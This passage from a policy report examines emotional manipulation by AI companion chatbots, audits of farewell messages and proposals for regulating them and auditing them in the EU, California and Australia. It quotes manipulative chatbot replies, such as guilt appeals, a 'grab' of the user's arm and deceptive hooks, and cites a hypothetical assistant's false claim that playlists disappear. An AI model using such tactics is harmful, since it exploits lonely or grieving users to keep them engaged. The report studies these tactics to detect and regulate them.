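Loneliness matters most for AI companions, which many lonely people use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companions do when a user tries to leave. The researchers first searched conversations with three chatbots for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and the rate was higher in longer conversations. A companion can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

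In an audit of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, and at the time it had no ads and sold no premium extras.

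The audit is good evidence that such replies are common and that a companion can operate without them, but weaker evidence of what the companies intended. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a user who picks a character written as jealous may expect it to object when she leaves.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Software randomly assigned Jessie's reply. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

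| Jessie's reply | Tactic's share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
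| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The remaining tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, appeared in 3.2% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The hook kept them 82 seconds longer. People who got it also sent about 16 times as many messages, but that ratio is large mainly because people who got the neutral reply sent hardly any.

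Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after every tactic, but not why they spent more time. Enjoyment and guilt did not measurably explain any of the effects. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so this evidence is weaker than the results in the table. A second experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding about the hook. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

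Another 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and said what they thought of the company. The neglect and restraint messages made them more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Readers also recognised the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to leave the app. A company that responded only to complaints would therefore probably stop using the neglect and restraint messages but keep the hook.

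### Staying longer out of annoyance

Someone who answers "You can't stop me" and then closes the app has spent a few extra seconds there and is perhaps angry, but it is not obvious that she has lost a choice. The exit button worked the whole time, and she chose to write the reply. Since anger increased the number of messages but did not explain the extra time, much of this "engagement" was angry replies to the software. A company that counts messages would record these replies as success, but a regulator should not count them all as impaired choice.

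The case that a chatbot subverted someone's autonomy is stronger for people who stayed out of politeness or because it hinted that it had one more thing to tell them. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. After a chatbot named Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". People who stay to spare a chatbot's feelings are probably making a mistake, because nothing suggests that Jessie would be hurt. Hinting at one more thing was deceptive if the chatbot had nothing particular to say, but otherwise it was closer to an ordinary teaser.

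The experiment has one serious limitation as evidence of impaired choice. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they wanted to leave. In ordinary use, a goodbye usually does express the user's own wish, so it gives investigators a rare written record of what she intended just before the software sent a message meant to change her mind.

The effect is also small in any one conversation. Eighty-two seconds every evening would add up to about eight hours a year, but only if the hook kept working all year. Experiments with a single conversation cannot show whether it would.

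### Influence that builds up over months

An official can at least point to each farewell message. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives an example with no single message to point to. A companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and promises it will always be there. When she feels misunderstood, it encourages her to come back and talk. A kind aunt might say any of this, but over several months the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of her friends.

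A list of dark patterns or a short A/B test is unlikely to catch emotional dependence that builds gradually. Suppose a design increases the time people spend with a companion by 1% a week, compounding. A one-week test would show a 1% difference, which most people would call trivial. After a year the difference would be 68% (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68). Real habits seldom grow so steadily, but the example shows why the length of a test can matter as much as its sample size.

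Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised study in 2025 in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the random assignment does not establish whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots more.

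*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, finds growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, but little evidence showing which design features cause harm across the population. It recommends legislating anyway because some of the harms are extreme, and it recommends using the law to get better data from companies.

### The EU KIDS Act

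The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Most press coverage was about the minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account independently, but Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that this is a small part of the draft, whose more than 40 articles deal almost entirely with how services are designed. Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

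For chatbots, the Commission chose design rules instead of a similar age limit. Many children already use chatbots. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

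Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small firms would have to monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch on such a chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

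Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text is narrower. Roeingh points out that it does not ban emotional engagement, so a chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager. Because the text says "likely", an authority could act before a child becomes dependent, which is useful when harm takes months to appear. But companies have to predict dependence with little research to guide them, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old very differently.

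Roeingh also sees a gap in the article because it does not expressly mention training, even though training makes many models so agreeable. The omission may matter less than it seems, because "system behaviours" ought to cover an agreeable manner whatever its cause, and a provider that could not remove the behaviour any other way would have to retrain the model.

The proposal's more concrete rule on memory would, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The stated reason is that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory can also make a companion chatbot seem to know the child, for example when it recalls yesterday's argument or a favourite song.

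The objection to limiting memory is that memory can also protect children. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday evening, a chatbot that no longer has a record of them on Tuesday may misinterpret what he writes next. The proposal therefore allows an exception where memory is necessary for safety. That exception covers an explicit disclosure like his, but it fits gradual warning signs less well. A girl's remark that she skipped lunch isn't alarming on its own, but somebody should notice if she says it every day for three weeks. The system can detect that pattern only if it stored the earlier remarks before anyone knew they mattered. A separate safety record that the chatbot could not use in friendly conversation would address much of the objection, but the company would then be storing exactly the kind of sensitive information that the rule is meant to limit.

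### California's companion law and Australia's bill

American states have moved faster, with 16 passing chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect at the start of the year and applies to adults as well as minors. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

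These duties deal with emergencies and false beliefs more than with dependence. A reminder every three hours does nothing about use between reminders. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging people to use the chatbot more, but the legislature removed those provisions. Unlike the KIDS Act, the law has no general rule against designs that foster dependence. It also excludes customer service bots, so it would not cover the music service's assistant.

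The Australian government's Digital Duty of Care bill would ban chatbots that seek to establish emotional intimacy with users, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. The House of Representatives passed the bill, which critics call "Orwellian", on 28 October 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

Protecting adults makes some sense, because JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors. A 70-year-old widower may be more at risk than many teenagers, and the KIDS Act would not protect him. But banning intimacy is a poor substitute for banning dependence. Some adults want intimacy from a companion, and many find it in chatbots not sold for that purpose. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between AI companions and other chatbots people use for company is not meaningful for policy. If so, much would depend on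 how courts interpret "seek", since a general-purpose chatbot that responds kindly when the widower writes about his wife is not obviously seeking intimacy.

### Attachment that people value

De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI companions can relieve loneliness. They also mention that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. Such grief shows that people were attached, but it does not show that their autonomy was impaired, since people also grieve for their dogs.

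Dependence differs from attachment because it makes leaving hard for someone who wants to leave, or crowds out other things they care about. A woman who enjoys talking to an AI companion for an hour each night and still sees her friends on Saturdays is attached to it. If she has tried and failed to stop four times, or stays home on Saturdays because the companion sends sulky messages when she goes out, she is closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who keeps taking a drug he wishes he didn't want.

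Officials can examine how companion software behaves, though they can seldom observe a user's private life. Roeingh suggests that the grey area begins when a companion acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Officials can look for all three behaviours in transcripts without judging whether a user's affection is healthy. Banning these behaviours would also take away little of what users value, because a companion can be warm and still end the conversation when asked.

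A ban on pleading by AI companions would miss one that never pleads but is better company than a man's friends, so that he stops calling them. He may say that he is content. Because he is an adult, that answer can be compared with his earlier life, and if he would have accepted this outcome beforehand, the law should probably not intervene. An 11-year-old has much less earlier life to compare with. She is still working out what she wants from friends, and the companion may be part of how she learns it. That is a good reason to keep age as a legal category even if the law also starts to protect people who are grieving, lonely or tired.

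## How to test an interface that is different for every user

To find out whether an AI companion pleads with its users, an official must first decide whose conversations to read. One child's transcript doesn't show how the software treats other children, or how it will treat that child next week. An investigator of the music service has the same difficulty, because the message about the funeral playlist is one of thousands of replies the assistant wrote that day, and it may never write that message again.

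### Testing the rule

Testing the rule that produces the replies makes more sense. The rule is everything that determines what a user sees: the model, its instructions, the data and offers it can use, and the process that tunes it. If x is what the system knows about a user and h is the conversation so far, the rule π gives each possible reply y a probability π(y | x, h). Two subscribers can get very different replies from the same rule, and one subscriber might get different replies if she asked the same question twice.

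An investigator can test the rule an interface follows, even if no two people see the same words, by randomly assigning people to different rules, for example to the current assistant or a more restricted one. She can measure the effect without reading any of the personalised material, which partly answers Willis's worry that such material comes in too many versions to examine. Someone would still have to read some of it to find out whether people stayed for good reasons.

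Manikandan describes another proposal by Willis that suits this approach. Companies would evaluate the effects of their designs against performance objectives that regulators set. A regulator might, for example, require that 95% of the subscribers who stay know what they will pay in January, and let the company decide how its assistant tells them.

A test of the rule does not settle every individual complaint. If a woman agreed to share her listening history because the assistant lied to her, her consent is probably invalid however well the assistant behaves on average, and her own transcript is the best evidence. The result also applies only to the version that the investigator tested, so a company that changes its model in March can't rely on an audit from January.

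### Logs, test accounts and simulated users

The most direct way to find out what a rule produces is to read a random sample of logged conversations. If an investigator reads n random transcripts and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate of problems is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean transcripts rule out a rate above 1% at that confidence level, but a service with a million conversations a year could still have nearly 10,000 bad ones. She is more likely to find problems if she reads more of the conversations in which the user asked to leave and then stayed, or later complained, but she then has to correct for this selection when she estimates how common the problems are.

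The tester should draw the sample of transcripts herself, because a company that picks them can leave out the worst. Besides the text, the logs need to include the time of each message, the data the model received and the offers it could have made. Without these, she cannot tell whether the assistant held an offer back until midnight.

Investigators can use test accounts, sometimes called sock puppets, without the company's help. They could set up two accounts with the same listening history, except that one includes a playlist for a funeral, and ask to cancel in the same words at the same time. One pair of conversations would prove little because a model's replies vary. If a message about loss appears in 60 of 200 conversations on the account with the funeral playlist and 5 of 200 on the other, the assistant is almost certainly responding to the playlist.

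Test accounts are hard to give a realistic three-year listening history, and a company may recognise them. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) reports that some businesses may already evade detection by blocking traffic from government networks. A test account also makes no real decision that the interface could impair, so it can provide process evidence but not outcome evidence.

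Simulated users have the same limitation. They are language models playing customers, and they can hold thousands of conversations overnight while the investigator varies their age, mood and stubbornness. This makes them useful for finding rare behaviour before a product is released. But a result such as 40% of simulated subscribers agreeing to stay only shows how one model responds to another. Simulated customers also tend to be articulate, and may never reveal how the assistant responds to someone who is drunk or furious. It is safer to treat any behaviour they uncover as a lead and look for it in the real logs.

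### Plain-version groups and endorsement tests

A company can measure an effect on real people by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on a plain version of the interface, perhaps 2% of users for a year. This can reveal influence that builds up slowly, but the group must be large enough to include rarer kinds of user. Only the company can run this comparison, and it could neglect the plain version. If the plain page's cancel link often fails, more people in that group stay, and the assistant's effect looks smaller than it is.

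*Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026) proposes that every digital service offer a fully functional version without personalisation, and make it the default. The requirement is meant to protect users, but it would also give regulators a version to compare with the personalised one. They would still need to assign users to versions at random, because otherwise people would choose which one to use.

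An endorsement test has to cover every group, including the one shown the plain page, because some people will regret a purchase whatever page they saw. The answers also depend on how the investigator explains the influence. "We manipulated you" and "We personalised your offer" could describe the same message but would get very different responses, so an independent auditor should write the explanation and try more than one wording.

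Indifference can distort the answers, as it may have in the bookshop experiment, and so can a change in what people want, as in the pianist's case. The test is best at detecting influence that depended on people not knowing about it.

### What regulators ask of detection tools

Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people who work on deceptive design in the European Union. Six were at data protection or consumer protection agencies, and the others were at a policy-making body, an NGO and a business. The sample is small and the interviewees' examples came mostly from websites, but few people do this work and researchers seldom ask them about it.

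Several had little use for the term "dark pattern" in their cases. One consumer protection official said the label meant nothing to them, and that what mattered was "something that violates the law". A program that labels a screen "nagging" is therefore not much help until somebody connects nagging to a particular legal provision. The practitioners also wanted:

- a timestamp on everything a tool collects;
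- a traceable path from the first capture to the conclusion, which one of them called a "chain of proof";
- data and methods that the company's own experts can check, preferably with open-source code;
- a human being who makes the final decision.

Most of the academic tools that Rossi and Parkin reviewed do not timestamp their data.

Regulators need help handling cases more than they need help finding suspects. One official remarked that they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years", so a tool that only finds more suspects may just lengthen the queue. The practitioners valued help with routine work, such as organising screenshots, finding earlier cases and checking whether a company had quietly restored an old design. Their opinions of language models were mixed. One agency found that a model spotted more possible dark patterns than its staff had, although the staff did not always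 agree with it. Others reported invented results, such as a tool wrongly flagging information as missing.

These requirements are harder to meet for a chatbot than for a cookie banner. A banner shows the same buttons when a company's expert reloads it, but an assistant can give the expert a better answer than it gave the auditor to the same question. The auditor would have to save the model version and settings, repeat each conversation many times and report how often each result occurred. The practitioners also expected businesses that wanted to avoid scrutiny to move deception to the back end, where a scan of the screen cannot detect it. An adaptive interface already makes many of its important decisions there, including when to make an offer.

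### Combining evidence from several disciplines

*Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (Gunawan, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares the evidence in seven legal cases, four European and three American, with the methods used in 79 studies of dark patterns and in industry user-experience research. All seven cases involved expert review of the interface. Gunawan and colleagues found no experiment run by an authority itself, although France's data protection authority cited outside studies in two decisions. In its case against Facebook, it cited research in which moving the "reject" button to a second screen raised cookie acceptance by 23.1%.

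Each method needs its own records if a court or another expert is to trust the result.

| Method | What it can establish | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Which designs are present | A shared list of patterns and the reviewers' expertise |
| User study | What people understand | The tasks, the interface and several kinds of data |
| Experiment | Whether a design changes behaviour | A realistic setting, a suitable control group and a representative sample |
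| Log analysis | Where people go and where they give up | Goals set in advance, and who is in the sample |
| A/B test | Which version does better on a chosen measure | The same, plus a comparison of the results |

Gunawan and colleagues recommend checking logs against other sources, because logs rarely show why people behaved as they did. An expert reviewer could find that the music service's assistant ignores a first request to cancel, and the logs could show that many conversations end there. Only a user study could establish whether those people changed their minds or thought they had already cancelled.

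Authorities can demand staff emails, training materials and customer records that academics never see, but they seldom attempt the experiments that academics know how to run. Gunawan and colleagues suggest that the two groups work together in "sweeps", in which authorities check many companies at once, less formally than in a prosecution.

Courts limit how much a case can rely on research into other products. American judges use the *Daubert* standard to assess whether an expert's method is reliable, and European courts usually treat research only as supporting evidence. A published experiment on another company's chatbot would probably strengthen a case against the music service, but it would not replace evidence about the service's own assistant.

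### An invented audit

The numbers in this audit are invented, and the design is a new combination of the methods above. An auditor randomly assigns 30,000 subscribers who ask the music service to cancel to three equal groups. The first group sees a plain page with only a confirmation link. The second gets a truthful assistant, which may describe its offers accurately and answer questions, but may not use listening history or choose when to make an offer. The third gets the full assistant, which the company normally uses. A month later, the auditor counts how many people in each group still subscribe.

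| Version | Stayed, out of 10,000 | Excess share of the full assistant against this version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 2,000 | 55% |
| Truthful assistant | 2,800 | 36% |
| Full assistant | 4,400 | – |

Luguri and Strahilevitz would presume a design unlawful when the excess share is above one half. The full assistant is above that threshold when the auditor compares it with the plain page (95% interval roughly 52% to 57%), but well below it when she compares it with the truthful assistant (roughly 34% to 39%). Neither interval includes one half, so the results disagree because of the choice of baseline, not chance.

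The truthful assistant is the fairer baseline here because it kept 800 more subscribers than the plain page by telling them about real offers. This baseline does not clear the company, since the full assistant kept another 1,600 and California's statute does not set the threshold at one half. The auditor still needs to find out why those 1,600 stayed.

In **process coding**, two people read 500 random transcripts from each assistant without knowing which assistant wrote them. They mark specific features, such as a false statement about playlists or a failure to act on a clear request to leave. The auditor has to check that the coders agree more often than they would by chance. If each coder finds guilt appeals in 10% of transcripts, they would agree on 82% of all transcripts by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)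 / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement.

Suppose the coders find the false claim that playlists disappear immediately in 150 of the full assistant's transcripts and 5 of the truthful assistant's. The auditor can then add a fourth group of 10,000 users, who get the full assistant with that claim removed. If 3,300 of them stay, the claim accounts for 1,100 of the original 4,400, or 25%.

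The coding could also help the company. Coders might find nothing false or manipulative in the transcripts, but see that the full assistant could offer a year at half price while the truthful one could offer only three months. In that case, many of the 1,600 would have stayed for a better deal, and the auditor should repeat the comparison with equal discounts.

In the **endorsement test**, the auditor tells everyone who stayed how their version worked and asks them to choose again, with a full refund if they leave. Suppose 12% of those who stayed with the truthful assistant now leave, compared with 30% of those who stayed with the full assistant. The truthful assistant then has 2,464 subscribers and the full assistant has 3,080, so the gap shrinks from 1,600 to 616. Most of the full assistant's advantage would have depended on something its users didn't know. If only 13% of its users left,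 the gap would still be 1,364, and the company could fairly argue that most people were content with what they had chosen.

Before the audit, the auditor chose one subgroup to examine separately, the subscribers whom the company's software had marked as likely to respond to messages about loss. Each version had 1,000 of them. If 300 stay with the truthful assistant and 750 with the full one, the excess share in this subgroup is 60%, compared with about 32% among everybody else. The full assistant would then fail the one-half test for the people it targets, even if it passes on average.

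### A sequence of questions for a regulator or court

The sequence of questions below is also this report's own synthesis. The practitioners in Rossi and Parkin's paper insist on a link to a legal provision, and Gunawan and colleagues recommend combining methods, but neither paper proposes these questions or this order.

1. **Which choice is at issue, and which law protects it?** Sharing data and cancelling a subscription may come under different laws, which require different proof.
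2. **Does the system block the choice, state something false or use a blacklisted design?** One confirmed example may be enough under a law that requires no measured effect. Under the substantial-effect standard, the investigation has to continue.
3. **What did the company build the system to achieve?** The instructions, the data it can use, the training reward and past A/B tests are the best evidence.
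4. **What does the system write, how often and to whom?** Logs and test accounts can answer this, and the investigator should look at what the system writes about every option, not only the one it promotes.
5. **How far does it change choices, overall and in groups named in advance?** She should use both a plain version and a truthful one as baselines. If neither comparison shows an effect in anyone, a case that depends on effect should normally end here.
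6. **What produces the effect?** She can remove the suspect content and measure again, or ask people what they believe about the price or the playlists.
7. **Do people stand by their choice once they know about the influence?** Widespread reversal, beyond what happens in the other groups, is strong evidence against the company. Endorsement is weaker evidence in its favour.
8. **What did the company know, and what can it explain?** It may have a good reason for a design that looks bad in the logs.

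A finding of impaired choice should normally rest on both process and outcome evidence, because the mortgage example showed that a large effect alone is not enough.

### Burden of proof and access to logs

Many of these questions cannot be answered without records that only the company has, so several groups have proposed that the company bear more of the burden of proof.

Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, writing for European Digital Rights, go furthest. They would require traders to prove their services are fair by design and by default, and to keep design logs and records of their experiments. Authorities would get access to A/B tests and to the goals a system optimises. When customers seek compensation, the law would presume that the practice caused their loss.

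BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, proposes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that businesses should have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory, quoting a 2024 study by Micklitz and colleagues, supports a similar rule, under which a trader would have to explain a practice and disclose the relevant evidence once there is some indication that it is unfair. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission consulted on a narrower reversal of the burden of proof, for cases in which authorities or consumers have disproportionate difficulty getting information.

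Fully reversing the burden of proof would require a company to prove that its assistant never manipulates anybody, which no company can do. A bakery that rents a chatbot could not afford a trial with 30,000 customers, and a rival could start a case against it with a handful of complaints. But if the agency keeps the whole burden, companies benefit from testing little and deleting their logs.

It seems fairer to shift the burden of proof in stages. The agency would first have to present specific evidence, such as a cluster of similar complaints or a clear difference between two test accounts. The company would then have to hand over its logs, instructions and test results and explain what the agency had found. The agency would still have to persuade the court. If a large company had kept no records, the court could assume the records would have counted against it. For a small business, the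 model's developer should supply most of the technical evidence.

### Privacy and experiments on customers

Logs that can show manipulation also contain private details about customers. Deleting a subscriber's name from her transcript would hardly make it anonymous if it still described her father's funeral. It is usually safest for the auditor to run her analysis on the company's servers and take away only totals and a few edited examples. Rossi and Parkin's practitioners had similar concerns about their own tools. One recommended using language models only in closed environments, and another warned against training them on sensitive data from investigations.

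Subgroup checks make the problem worse, because an auditor can't test how the assistant treats bereaved people without knowing who is bereaved. She can often use the categories that the company's system already acts on, as in the invented audit, without collecting anything new.

Random assignment raises a different worry because the auditor knowingly exposes some customers to an assistant she suspects of manipulating them. But the company was going to use that assistant on everybody, so an experiment that moves two thirds of subscribers to a plain page or a truthful assistant reduces the exposure. Making the assistant more manipulative to see what happens would be much harder to justify. The auditor should use the company's past tests before running a new one, stop the experiment early if the harm is obvious, and refund people afterwards.

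Informed consent beforehand, as the DETOUR bill proposed, is generally a good rule. But full disclosure would spoil this kind of test, because people behave differently when they know that an assistant may be trying to manipulate them. A reasonable compromise is to get general consent to research, have an independent ethics board approve the plan, and explain everything at the end. Even that explanation needs care, because some people would rather not learn that a music service used their grief to sell them a subscription.

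A plain version of an AI companion could be dangerous if it dropped the procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, so every version in a test has to keep such protections.

### Errors in both directions

An audit can wrongly flag honest persuasion or wrongly pass a manipulative system. A company that fears the first mistake may tell its assistant to stop mentioning discounts, which would deprive customers of useful information. If an audit makes the second mistake, the company can advertise that its manipulative system passed.

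Combining evidence changes the balance between missing harmful systems and wrongly flagging harmless ones. Suppose that a transcript check and a test of effects each miss 20% of harmful systems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Requirement | Harmful systems missed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either test flags the system | 4% | 19% |
| Both tests flag the system | 36% | 1% |

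It would be sensible to open an investigation when either test indicates a problem, and to impose a fine only when both do. This fits how Rossi and Parkin's practitioners already work, since they accept rough indicators when choosing whom to investigate but want solid proof before they act. The real figures would be less clear-cut, because both tests can make the same mistake. If the company left its worst conversations out of the logs and kept the customers involved out of the experiment, both tests would miss the problem.
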